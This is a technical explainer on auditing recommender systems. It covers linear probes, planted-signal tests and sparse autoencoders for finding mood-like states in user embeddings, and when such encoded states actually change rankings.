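measured AUROC = 0.5 + (*a* − *b*) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

For the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, with 88 per cent sensitivity and specificity and a base rate of 10 per cent, *a* (the share of people screening positive who are depressed) is 0.45 and *b* (the share of those screening negative who are depressed) is 0.015. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.75 would then score 0.61, and one with a true AUROC of 0.60 would score 0.54, so improving the labels may help more than improving the probe.

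A study with too few cases can also miss a fairly good probe. With ten crises among 10,000 people, a useless probe will score between about 0.32 and 0.68 in 95 per cent of studies, and a fairly good probe could score within that range. The auditor can also train the probe on a quarter, a half and all of the training data. If the score is still rising when the probe uses all the data, more data would probably raise it further.

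The embeddings may also contain the information in a form that a single weighted sum can't detect. If half of all people scroll more when they are low and the other half scroll less, the average difference between bad and good evenings is close to zero, even though each person's change is obvious. A small neural network might recover the pattern from the size of the deviation, but the auditor should then run a control task again. Hewitt and Liang found that limiting a network to ten hidden units raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

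A single probe for all questions can miss useful information in a model's hidden states. On one of Mehrafarin and Konstas's 25 tasks, the probe for one model had an AUROC of only 0.52. But accuracy on that task rose from 56 to 86 per cent when they built a separate direction for each question from that question's own hidden states and rotated the model's state towards it. Moods may likewise need a separate direction for each person, which would require far more answers from each person.

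The auditor may also have probed the wrong layer, or a long-term vector that leaves out recent weeks. Testing every layer takes little compute, but the auditor should use the training data to choose the layer, as with λ. Comparing layers can also mislead. In a language model that Hewitt and colleagues studied, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers. Using conditional probing, they found that the information that depended on context persisted and only the information already available in the input layer faded.

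### Planting a known signal

The best way to find out whether a test can detect a signal is to plant one and look for it. Zheng and colleagues did this in their audit after finding no consistent benefit from personal weights, to check whether their method could have detected real preferences. They randomly assigned each user a favourite kind of content information and boosted its contribution to that user's scores during training and testing. Then they checked how well the learned weights revealed the favourite. The table gives the AUROC at four boost strengths.

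| Dataset | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua ShortVideo | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| KuaiRand-27K | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| MicroLens-100K | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Amazon-Baby | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

Detection improved as the signal got stronger on all four datasets, so the method works when the signal is strong enough. But on the last two, the weakest signal was almost undetectable. A negative result on MicroLens-100K therefore can't rule out a preference of that strength, while the same result on KuaiRand-27K is more informative. The researchers tested each strength only once, so differences as small as 0.50 against 0.51 are not meaningful.

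To plant a mood, an auditor picks a fifth of each person's evenings at random and, in a copy of the log, changes some of the events on those evenings, for instance by adding repeats of the same song and quick skips. The auditor then runs the altered log through the frozen encoder and trains a new probe to identify the altered evenings from the resulting vectors. Repeating this with 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent of events changed shows how large a change in behaviour has to be before the test detects it. An auditor who has access only to saved vectors can instead add a small fixed vector to a random fifth of them. This tests whether the probe and the sample size are adequate to detect a signal, but not whether the encoder would have preserved it.

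Unlike in Zheng and colleagues' work, the recommender here never trains on the planted signal. The test therefore shows whether the existing encoder passes the signal on, but not whether a recommender would learn to represent it. An auditor who builds their own recommender can test both by planting the signal before training.

If the probe finds the planted evenings at 10 per cent but not the real evenings of low mood, low mood probably doesn't change people's behaviour that much in the way the auditor planted. It may still change their behaviour in other ways.

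## Searching for state features without labels, using sparse autoencoders

An auditor can fit a linear probe only for a state they have thought of and have labels for. A platform's staff might have ten million user embeddings but only 150 mood reports, and might not have guessed that the model encodes whether someone reopens the app within a minute of closing it. Training a *sparse autoencoder* requires no labels. This network rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few *features* from a large learned dictionary, and the auditor then works out what the features stand for. The auditor needs labels only at the end, to check the few features that look relevant.

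A probe is the better tool when there are thousands of good labels for a known state, because it is trained to detect that state. An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct embeddings accurately, so it may not learn a feature for a state that barely changes them.

### Why an averaged embedding is a sum of patterns

The method depends on user embeddings being mixtures of typical behaviour patterns, such as "buys for a dog" or "watches football". Kozaczuk and colleagues, who work at Amazon, derive this for embeddings that average over single interactions. Suppose a user has T interactions, and interaction *t* contributes a vector **f**ₜ, for instance the vector of the item they bought. Then

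**u** = (1/T) Σₜ **f**ₜ

Now sort the interactions by pattern. If a share αₖ of them follows pattern *k*, there are about αₖT of these, and their vectors average roughly **d**ₖ, the typical vector for that pattern. Adding up the groups gives

**u** ≈ Σₖ αₖ **d**ₖ

If the typical vectors are (1.0, 0.0) for cooking and (0.2, 0.9) for breakups, someone who watches 70 cooking videos and 30 breakup videos has an embedding of about (0.76, 0.27). Anyone who knows the two typical vectors can work back to the shares of 0.7 and 0.3. In practice, nobody knows the patterns or the shares. There may also be more patterns than entries in the embedding, so the patterns' directions overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. It is often still possible to recover the patterns and shares because each person follows only a few patterns.

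The derivation treats interactions as independent draws. This is a problem for studying states, because forty videos in one night and forty over a month give the same average unless **f**ₜ includes the time. Neural encoders process each interaction in the context of the others, so for them the formula is only a hypothesis, which the Amazon researchers then tested.

### The autoencoder and its loss

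The autoencoder first turns the embedding into a list of feature activations **h**, then uses these to rebuild the embedding:

**h** = ReLU(W_enc **u** + **b**)

**û** = W_dec **h**

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The activation hⱼ estimates how much of pattern *j* the user shows, and column *j* of the matrix W_dec estimates the pattern's direction. Training adjusts both matrices and **b** to minimise

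L = ‖**û** − **u**‖² + λ Σⱼ hⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activations, so most of them end up at zero. The columns of W_dec have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the activations tiny and the columns very long.

The loss also determines which patterns get a feature. Suppose a pattern adds a component of size *s* to a share *q* of the embeddings, and no other feature overlaps with it. Leaving it out costs *s*² for each of those embeddings. With a feature for it, the best activation is *s* − λ/2, and the average saving over all embeddings is

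saving = q (s − λ/2)²  if s > λ/2, and 0 otherwise

The autoencoder therefore learns no feature for a state that shifts embeddings by less than λ/2, however common the state is. A feature for a state present in one embedding in 1,000 reduces the training loss by 1/200 as much as a feature for an equally strong taste present in one in five.

Lowering λ lets the autoencoder capture fainter patterns but makes more features active at once, which makes each one harder to interpret. Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues measured this trade-off on a film recommender in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025). They replaced the recommender's hidden states with the autoencoder's reconstructions and checked how well the recommender still predicted each person's next film. They scored accuracy with NDCG@10, which is higher when the right film appears nearer the top of a list of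 ten.

| λ | Active features | Variance explained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder | – | – | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 102 | 96% | 0.098 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 85% | 0.095 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 68% | 0.087 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 6% | 0.041 |

They chose 0.1, where the features also matched film genres best.

A reconstruction can be close to the original embedding and still change the ranking. *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (Arviv, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a third term to the training loss, the average squared difference between the recommender's scores before and after reconstruction. Without this term, the top-30 lists from reconstructed embeddings agreed poorly with the original lists. Weighting the term too heavily made the features less sparse and less coherent. An auditor who wants to find everything an embedding encodes should probably leave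 it out, because it favours information that affects the scores.

### How a language model names the features

Training produces numbered features without names. *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes an early automatic method for recommenders that generates a description of each feature from item titles or categories, then gives the description a confidence score. Kozaczuk and colleagues show a language model ten users who strongly activate a feature and ten random users who don't activate it, with a summary of what each user bought or watched. The model returns a name such as "Premium_Dog_Food_Buyers", a one-sentence description and a confidence score. The researchers exclude features that score below 0.6 from later searches.

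A feature's name can refer only to what is in the summaries. For shoppers, the summaries listed purchase categories, and the prompt forbade claims about brands, prices or timing because the embeddings contained none of these. For film viewers, the prompt forbade claims about when people watched because the dataset has no viewing times. If a feature in a video app is active for people who watch at 3 a.m., but the summaries list only titles, the language model might call it "fans of sad songs". It might also find no pattern and report low confidence, and the filter would then discard the feature. The researchers expect low scores for features that the vocabulary can't describe, so an auditor looking for states should read the rejected features first.

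Some features track how much people use a service. To find these in the film data, the researchers compared each feature's most active users with other users who had watched about as many films. If no genre or era was significantly more common in the first group, they renamed the feature "heavy-watcher engagement axis". Before this check, the language model had named such features as if they reflected a taste. A feature that tracks heavy watching could likewise be mislabeled "lonely" or "addicted".

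The choice of language model matters too. When the researchers replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Llama 3.3 70B for one set of shopping features, the new names were similar, but nearly every confidence score was about 0.92, so the filter removed nothing.

### Recovering 75 planted patterns

Kozaczuk and colleagues first tested whether an autoencoder can recover patterns they had planted. They defined 75 shopping patterns, such as "new parent" and "coffee connoisseur", and gave each of 100,000 invented users between two and six of them. They used a language model to write the purchase histories, which had a median of 55 orders, with 5 to 20 per cent of the orders being unrelated noise. They turned each product name into a vector, averaged the vectors for each user's purchases and trained an autoencoder with 300 features on these averages. They counted a pattern as recovered if at least one feature's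 direction had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the pattern's true direction, where 1 means the directions are identical.

The autoencoder recovered most patterns even when the researchers compressed the embeddings to 16 numbers, though a simple clustering method did equally well at that size. The researchers then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to recommend products from the same histories, and repeated the test on its 256-number user embeddings. The autoencoder recovered 73 of the 75 patterns from these embeddings, compared with all 75 from averaged product vectors.

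| Method | Patterns recovered from the transformer | Similarity to users' true shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 97% | 0.58 |
| Independent component analysis | 59% | 0.53 |
| Clustering (k-means) | 52% | 0.45 |
| Principal components | 0% | 0.25 |

The last column compares each user's estimated mixture of patterns with the true one. The best possible linear estimate would score 0.78, so the autoencoder was much better at finding the patterns than at measuring how strongly each user showed them. The median correlation between a single feature and its best-matching pattern was only 0.28. So an auditor who finds a plausible feature shouldn't treat its activation as an accurate score for each person.

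The planted patterns were also easier to find than most states would be. Each had its own typical products, and each user's few patterns made up at least 80 per cent of their history. A bad night may account for 2 per cent of someone's history and involve the same videos as any other night. The researchers also shuffled each history before training the transformer, so the test can't show whether an autoencoder would recover a pattern in the order or timing of events.

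### Shoppers and film viewers

To study real shoppers, the researchers used a public dataset of 1.8 million Amazon purchases by 5,027 Americans, some of whom had reported life events in a survey. They counted each person's purchases by category in six-month windows and compressed the counts to 128 numbers. They then trained an autoencoder with 512 features, about 23 of which were active at a time.

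Each search started with a written description of a group. A language model rated each feature's relevance to the description from 0 to 10, and the system ranked users by their activations on features that scored 5 or more. For a group of *n* people, *lift* is the share of the top *n* users who belong to the group, divided by the share of all users who do. The average lift was 1.93 for six groups defined by purchases, such as gardeners and pet owners.

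For two life events, becoming a parent and moving home, the average lift was 5.3. Movers made up 21.5 per cent of users, so even a perfect ranking would have given them a lift of only 4.65, and the lift for new parents must have been at least 5.9. New parents made up 5.2 per cent of users, so they were at least 30 per cent of the 226 people at the top of their ranking. The average AUROC for the two events was a more modest 0.72, because lift reflects only the top of the ranking.

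This is strong evidence that an auditor can find a change in someone's life without training on labels for it. But the researchers left out other events in the survey, including divorces and job changes, because too few people had reported them or because they weren't associated with changes in the categories people bought. The result therefore describes events that show up clearly in purchases, and it may not apply to someone whose relationship ended last week.

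The film data came from MovieLens, a public dataset with a million ratings by 6,040 users. The researchers trained two transformer recommenders, SASRec and BERT4Rec, and for each one an autoencoder with 1,024 features. They searched for 32 audiences, such as fans of Alfred Hitchcock, and counted someone as a fan if they had watched at least three matching films. The average lift was 2.53 for SASRec and 2.38 for BERT4Rec, which was not significantly different from the clustering method's 2.16 and 2.41. The autoencoders, however, gave a score to 98 per cent of the people in these audiences, compared with 81 to 85 per cent for clustering.

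Film titles had supplied both the names and the definition of a fan, so the language model might just have been matching titles. To check, the researchers also searched for 14 groups defined by age, gender or occupation, which they had kept out of every earlier step. Lift was about 2 for both recommenders, and AUROC was 0.58 for SASRec and 0.60 for BERT4Rec. A method that compared descriptions directly with film titles had an AUROC of 0.54. The features therefore contain some information beyond titles, but the search recovered little of it. Classifiers that Hua and colleagues trained with labels on the same two types of recommender did better.

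None of these datasets has mood labels. The researchers also analysed fixed snapshots rather than how a person's features change over time, which an auditor needs to know to distinguish a state from a trait.

### Changing recommendations through single features

An auditor can also use a feature as a direction in which to move an embedding. Klenitskiy and colleagues used features this way to control recommenders that process histories as sequences. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on the hidden states of a film recommender and picked the feature that correlated best with each genre. The correlations averaged 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best single entries of the original hidden states. Other features were active for Japanese animation, films from the 1980s or films in languages other than English, although the recommender was not given any of this information.

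They then set one feature to a chosen value and generated recommendations from the altered hidden state. One user's list was originally mostly action films and thrillers. Setting the science fiction feature to 2 added several new science fiction films, and setting it to 5 made the whole list science fiction, though much of it was still action or thriller. For another user, a value of −2 removed all science fiction. Across all test users, raising any of the five genre features they tested made its genre steadily more common. Values between −2 and 2 mostly lowered accuracy by less than 10 per cent, but values above 5 or below −5 could lower it considerably.

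The features controlled genres about as well as directions from linear probes trained on genre labels. But ordinary activations are never negative and rarely reach 5, so the largest changes involve hidden states that real users rarely or never produce. Testing whether a ranking relies on a feature in ordinary use requires a more careful intervention.

Spišák, Peška and colleagues (*From Knots to Knobs*, 2026) extend this kind of control to recommenders that compress a user's clicks into one embedding and then expand it into a score for every item. They insert a sparse autoencoder between these two steps and present its features as "knobs" that a user or an editor could turn. Some of these recommenders tolerate the insertion better than others.

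Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, found features for popularity by inventing users. They took real film histories and replaced every film with a random popular one, then made a second version with random unpopular films. History length stayed the same, so any difference in activations came from the choice of films. For each feature, they calculated

d = (mean activation with popular films − mean activation with unpopular films) / typical standard deviation

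They then lowered features with a positive *d* and raised those with a negative one. The share of unpopular items among the recommendations rose from 49 to 62 per cent, while accuracy fell from 0.117 to 0.111. Adding random noise to the same features lowered accuracy by the same amount but raised the share of unpopular items only to 55 per cent. The same comparison is important for state features, because almost any disturbance of an embedding changes some recommendations.

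A feature with a convincing label may have only a small effect on recommendations. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter, 2026) trained an autoencoder with 50 features on product vectors from a simple recommender for Amazon's fashion department. Many of the features had labels as broad as "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", but six were clearly linked to women's fashion. Multiplying the activations of these six by 1.5 raised the share of women's products in 50 users' recommendations from 53 to 54 per cent, and halving them lowered it to 52 per cent. The recommendation lists before and after these changes overlapped by about 97 per cent.

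### Random directions can score almost as well

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on the usual evidence that autoencoders find meaningful features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained ordinary autoencoders on a language model's hidden states, along with constrained versions whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting points (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). The constrained features had almost no chance of lining up with any particular concept in the model. The table gives the results for one popular type of autoencoder.

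| Measure | Fully trained | Directions close to random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Each autoencoder had 73,728 features, and with that many, some will match almost any concept by chance. A feature's clear name and a successful intervention on it are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

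The researchers also planted 3,200 features in artificial vectors of 100 numbers. When the features differed in frequency, as they do in practice, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. This is the more worrying result for an auditor, because an acute crisis is rare and an autoencoder could miss a feature that encodes it.

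Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself. Across two language models, fully trained autoencoders were significantly better than restricted versions at detecting concepts in 21 of 30 comparisons and at changing facts in 20 of 30.

Kozaczuk and colleagues reply that the problem is less serious for user embeddings, because their autoencoders have far fewer features relative to the size of the embedding. The language-model autoencoders had 32 features for every entry of the hidden state, while the Amazon ones had four per entry of the user embedding. On the planted shopping patterns, the near-random version matched the ordinary one only when the embeddings were very short, which again meant many features per entry. The reply is reasonable, but they tested it only on synthetic data and left the near-random version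 out of their work on real shoppers and viewers. An auditor should include it, since training one more autoencoder on user embeddings takes little compute.

### Looking for late-night compulsive viewing

Suppose an auditor of a short-video app wants to know whether its session embeddings contain a feature for compulsive late-night viewing. The app's encoder receives the time of each view, so the embeddings could contain this information. The auditor sets aside 400 people who report every morning whether they stayed up watching longer than they meant to. The auditor then trains an autoencoder with 1,024 features on two million session embeddings from everyone else, each made up of 256 numbers.

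If the state occurs in one session in 1,000, the autoencoder may not learn a feature for it. The auditor can make the state more common in the training data by including a larger share of sessions after midnight. Subtracting each person's average embedding may also help, because it removes lasting tastes. But the embedding can then show less of a pattern than usual for that person, as well as more. Feature activations can't be negative, so the autoencoder may need two features for one pattern, one for increases and one for decreases.

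To name a feature, the auditor gives the language model session summaries that include the hour, the gaps between videos, how long the person watched each one and how often they skipped. Half the summaries should come from sessions in which the feature is active, and half from sessions of similar length at the same hour in which it is inactive. Without this matching, the model will probably name the feature after the time of night. A good name might be "long runs of short videos after midnight, few skips". It shouldn't include "compulsive", because nothing in the log shows that the person wanted to stop.

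The auditor can adapt Ahmadov and Mansoury's invented users to test what activates the feature. In one version of a user's history, the auditor moves the session from 3 a.m. to 3 p.m. but keeps the same videos. In another, the auditor keeps the hour but spreads the videos over a week. If only the first change switches the feature off, it is mainly tracking the time of day.

The auditor should choose a feature by its name and behaviour, then test it against the answers of the 400 labelled people, without looking at those answers beforehand. Testing all 1,024 features at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce about 51 apparent matches by chance. If the auditor wants to search with labels, they can use half the people to pick a feature and the other half to test it. An AUROC of 0.64 for separating a person's bad nights from their other nights would be interesting only if minutes watched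 after midnight, and the best feature chosen in the same way from a near-random autoencoder, both did clearly worse.

A low score may also mean that the autoencoder has split the state into several features, such as one for late-night comedy and one for late-night gaming videos. Klenitskiy and colleagues found one feature for the *Star Wars* films in general and others for single episodes. In the planted shopping data, Kozaczuk and colleagues merged features whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.45. For averaged embeddings of 128 numbers, this raised the median correlation between features and true patterns from about 0.35 to 0.70. The auditor can also merge similar features by adding up their activations, then test the sum on labelled people whose data wasn't used to choose the features. It is worth testing the features separately first, because one may be active mainly for nurses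 coming home from a late shift, and merging would hide that difference.

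## Why an encoded state need not change the ranking

Finding low mood in a recommender's user embeddings, whether with a probe or an autoencoder feature, doesn't show that the encoded mood affects what anyone sees. Neural networks often retain information that their task doesn't require, so the ranking might be the same without it. Even if a state affects the scores, it may raise all of them equally and leave the order unchanged.

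### Information a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a language task for which a chosen property was useless, then probed them for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained another network on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. They then froze both networks and trained a probe (a small nonlinear neural network) to tell past from present tense in other sentences. They repeated the experiment for whether subjects and objects were singular or plural.

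The table gives the probe's accuracy for one type of network. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Property | Varied during training | Never varied during training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The probe did almost equally well whether or not the property could have been useful. Much of the information came from the initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When the researchers trained on the full dataset from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. Even with random word vectors, some information about tense remained when it was useless. The probe scored 63.1 per cent on the network trained only on the past tense and 63.8 per cent on the one trained on mixed tenses. A music recommender that starts from vectors made by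 a separate audio model could likewise inherit information about how sad a song sounds, even if that information doesn't help it predict plays.

The researchers also ran a test without real language. They trained a network to detect whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter, and inserted a *c* at a random place in half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still identify the strings that contained it with accuracy far above chance.

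In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) give an example small enough to check by hand. A network receives three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and computes three internal values:

h₁ = i + j,  h₂ = i + j + k,  h₃ = k

output = 0 · h₁ + 1 · h₂ + 0 · h₃

For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the internal values are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe can recover *i* + *j* from h₁ without error, but changing h₁ from 3 to 100 leaves the output at 6. The sum still affects the output through h₂, which also contains it. In a recommender with several user vectors, an auditor could find low mood in a vector that the later stages ignore and wrongly conclude that the ranking relies on it. The auditor could also clear that vector, see no change, and overlook another copy that the ranking depends on.

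### When removing a state reorders two items

For a recommender that scores items with a dot product, a short calculation shows when an encoded state can affect their order. Let **w** be a vector of length 1 that points in the direction in which the embedding encodes the state. The user's embedding contains an amount **u** · **w** of it. To remove the state, subtract that amount:

**u**′ = **u** − (**u** · **w**) **w**

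The score of item *i* then changes by

**u**′ · **v**ᵢ − **u** · **v**ᵢ = −(**u** · **w**)(**w** · **v**ᵢ)

If **w** · **v**ᵢ is zero, the state has no effect on that item's score. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the same condition for any output that is a weighted sum. The output does not depend on a concept exactly when its weights are at right angles to the concept's direction. One of the paper's examples is a model that screens job applications, which may represent an applicant's gender but should not score the applicant differently because of it.

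A ranking can ignore a state under a weaker condition, because only the gaps between scores determine the order. When the state is removed, A's lead over B changes by

−(**u** · **w**) × **w** · (**v**_A − **v**_B)

The effect on the gap between two items' scores is zero whenever the items have the same component along **w**, however large that component is. If the components differ, the order changes only if the effect is larger than the existing gap and in the opposite direction.

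In this example, a user has the embedding **u** = (1, 0.5, 2). The third number encodes distress, so **w** = (0, 0, 1). The table gives the scores of item A and two versions of item B before and after setting the third number to zero.

| Item | Score with distress | Score without distress |
|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0, 0.3) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| B = (0.6, 0.4, 0.3) | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| B = (0.6, 0.4, 0.6) | 2.0 | 0.8 |

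With the first version of B, distress contributes 0.6 to both scores. That is more than a third of A's total, but A leads by 0.2 with or without it. The second version differs only in its third number. Distress now contributes 1.2 to B's score and puts B ahead by 0.4, and B loses the lead when distress is removed. A probe on the user's embedding would give the same result for both versions, because the embedding is the same and only the item has changed.

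In a catalogue of millions, the items are very unlikely to all have the same component along **w**, so a state that the retrieval vector encodes linearly will almost always affect some gaps between scores. To find out how much, an auditor who has the item vectors can calculate **w** · **v**ᵢ for every candidate. Suppose **u** · **w** is 2 and these values differ by at most 0.01. Removing the state then changes any gap by at most 0.02, so an item that leads by 0.2 stays in front. But thousands of items may have nearly equal scores around the retrieval cut-off, where a change of 0.02 could decide which ones reach the ranker.

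The ranker is usually a neural network, so its scores are not plain dot products. A similar rule still holds for small changes. Write ∇sᵢ for the gradient of item *i*'s score, the list of rates at which the score changes as each number in **u** increases. If the state's component grows by a small amount ε, A's lead over B changes by about

ε **w** · (∇s_A − ∇s_B)

In a neural network, the effect of encoded distress on a video's score depends on the rest of the user's embedding. The same amount of distress could therefore reorder two videos for one user but not for another.

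### When every score moves by the same amount

A state that raises all scores equally can still change what happens to the user. In the first version of the example, A had a score of 1.6 with distress and 1.0 without it. If the app sends a notification whenever the best available item scores above 1.5, this person gets one because of the distress, even though the ranking is unchanged. The app might also show more adverts when scores are high, on the assumption that people who are keen on everything in the feed will tolerate more interruptions. An auditor who compares only the order of the items would miss both effects, so the scores are worth comparing too.

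Adding the same amount to every score from one model can change the order of a feed that combines items scored by different models. Suppose one model scores recommended videos and another scores posts by friends, and only the first uses an embedding that encodes distress. Adding 0.6 to every video's score doesn't change the order of the videos, but it may push all of them above the friends' posts.

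Something similar can happen inside a single ranker that predicts several actions. Such a model typically computes a number called a *logit* for each action and converts it into a probability with σ, the function that the linear probe also uses. A post's score is the weighted sum of these probabilities. Suppose a like has weight 1 and a reply has weight 5. Suppose also that a certain state makes people more likely to reply to anything, and that the model therefore adds 1 to the reply logit of every post.

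| Post | Like logit | Reply logit | Score | Reply logit in the state | Score in the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −3 | 0.88 + 5 × 0.047 = 1.12 | −2 | 0.88 + 5 × 0.119 = 1.48 |
| B | 0 | −2 | 0.50 + 5 × 0.119 = 1.10 | −1 | 0.50 + 5 × 0.269 = 1.84 |

A leads by 0.02 before the change and trails by 0.37 after it, although the state adds the same amount to both posts' reply logits. This happens because σ is nearly flat for very negative logits and gets steeper towards zero. Adding 1 to the logit raises the chance of a reply by 7 percentage points for A and by 15 for B, and the weight of 5 multiplies that difference. The order by likes alone and the order by replies alone both stay the same.

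If the company gave replies a weight of 1, A would lead in both cases. The company could therefore make its ranking rely on a state, or stop it from doing so, by changing one weight, without retraining the model or altering any embedding. Outsiders can't do this calculation for a feed such as X's, whose published code came without these weights.

### Probe weights and the difference between group means

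These calculations all assume that the auditor knows the direction **w**. The two obvious candidates, which usually differ, are the weights of the linear probe and the state direction, which is the difference between the average embeddings of people in and out of the state.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use brain recordings to explain how a linear classifier can give a large weight to a measurement that contains none of the signal. If one sensor records a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat, the best classifier subtracts the second reading from the first. Its weights are (1, −1), so the second sensor gets as large a weight as the first. Similarly, one number in a user embedding might reflect distress plus general activity, and another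 only general activity. A good probe would use the second number to correct the first.

In another of their examples, the average reading is (1.5, 0) in one group and (−1.5, 0) in the other. The groups differ only in the first number, so the difference between the means is **Δ** = (3, 0). But the two numbers also vary together within each group, with the covariance matrix

Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

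The best linear classifier has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹**Δ**, here (1, 2), so the number that doesn't differ between the groups gets twice the weight of the one that does. This weighting improves detection, raising the correlation with the group from 0.83 for the first number alone to 0.92.

These readings can serve as user embeddings, with two items to rank, P = (1, −0.5) and Q = (0, 1). If the recommender scores items by dot product, the average score of item *i* among people in the state exceeds its average among other people by exactly **Δ** · **v**ᵢ.

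| Item | Probe weights · item vector | Mean difference · item vector |
|---|---|---|
| P = (1, −0.5) | 0 | 3 |
| Q = (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |

People in the state have scores for P that average 3 points higher, and their scores for Q are no different. Going by the probe weights, the auditor would wrongly conclude that the state affects Q but not P.

Haufe and colleagues also show how to convert the probe weights into the pattern that the signal leaves in the data, by multiplying them by the covariance matrix. Here, Σ(1, 2) = (0.42, 0), which points the same way as **Δ**. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that for this type of classifier, fitted without a penalty, the conversion completely removes the influence of entries that only cancel noise. With a penalty on large weights, the result is only approximate, so it is simpler to calculate the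 mean difference directly. The probe weights and the mean difference point the same way if the entries of the embedding are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Standardising the entries makes the variances equal but leaves the correlations in place. An auditor who fitted the probe to standardised entries also has to divide each weight by that entry's standard deviation before comparing the weights with item vectors.

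*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) finds the same divergence for concept directions inside neural networks. It adds that directions taken from classifier weights depend on penalty strength and random seeds, particularly when data are scarce. With a few hundred mood reports, the weights could therefore vary noticeably between fits while the probe's AUROC barely changes.

The probe weights are the right choice for testing whether someone could detect the state, and how reliably. The mean difference is better for showing how embeddings change with the state and which items gain from that change. However, it includes everything that differs between the groups. Fel and colleagues recommend it when the other factors are controlled, and comparing the same person's good and bad evenings partly controls for them.

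### Does training keep only what pays?

The best argument for treating encoding as evidence of use is that embeddings have limited space. A user embedding has perhaps 128 numbers to summarise thousands of interactions, so information that doesn't help predict clicks takes up room that useful information could fill. If the embedding encodes low mood, that is presumably because the information improves predictions, which it can only do if the model uses it.

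Matrix factorisation, a simple method that learns one vector per user and one per item, allows a precise version of this argument. *ImplicitSLIM and How it Improves Embedding-based Collaborative Filtering* (2024) gives the loss, which in this notation is

Σ (xᵤᵢ − **u** · **v**ᵢ)² + r_p Σ ‖**u**‖² + r_q Σ ‖**v**ᵢ‖²

where xᵤᵢ records whether the user chose the item, and r_p and r_q set the penalties on long vectors. Suppose part of **u** is at right angles to every item vector. It contributes nothing to any prediction, but the penalty still charges r_p times its squared length. The best solution therefore sets it to zero, and whatever remains in **u** must affect the score of at least one item.

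A component can reduce the squared error without affecting the order. For example, one that tracks how much someone watches could raise all of that person's scores equally. The argument is stronger for Bayesian Personalized Ranking, a common alternative that trains the model to score chosen items above items the user didn't choose. Its loss depends only on gaps between scores, so with the same penalty, a component that raises every score equally would also shrink to zero.

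The argument is sound for a fully trained recommender of that kind, where a state with its own direction in the user vectors must change at least some of the gaps between item scores. But the changes may be too small to reorder anything the user sees. The argument also does not show that the component survived because of mood. It may have survived because it predicts a taste for sad songs, which is more common among people in low spirits.

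Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*, tried to prove a more general result. Let *c* stand for whether the user clicks, ĉ for the recommender's prediction and *d* for some fact about the user. They show that

I(c; ĉ) > H(c | d)  implies  I(ĉ; d) > 0

Here *I* is the information that two quantities share, and *H(c | d)* is the uncertainty left about the click once *d* is known. If the recommender predicts well enough, its predictions must contain information about *d*, and the user embedding must contain at least as much. The researchers conclude that any meaningful recommender leaks information about any characteristic of its users.

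That conclusion goes too far, because the theorem's condition is very hard to meet when a fact only weakly affects clicks. Suppose people are in a low mood on half of their visits, and click on 55 per cent of suggestions then and 45 per cent otherwise. The uncertainty about whether they click is 1 bit, and knowing their mood reduces it only to 0.993 bits. For the theorem to apply, the recommender's predictions would have to remove more than 0.993 bits of uncertainty, which means being wrong fewer than about six times in 10,000. No recommender is that accurate, so the theorem leaves open whether the embedding contains mood. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the predictions correlate with *d*, not that the recommender relies on *d*.

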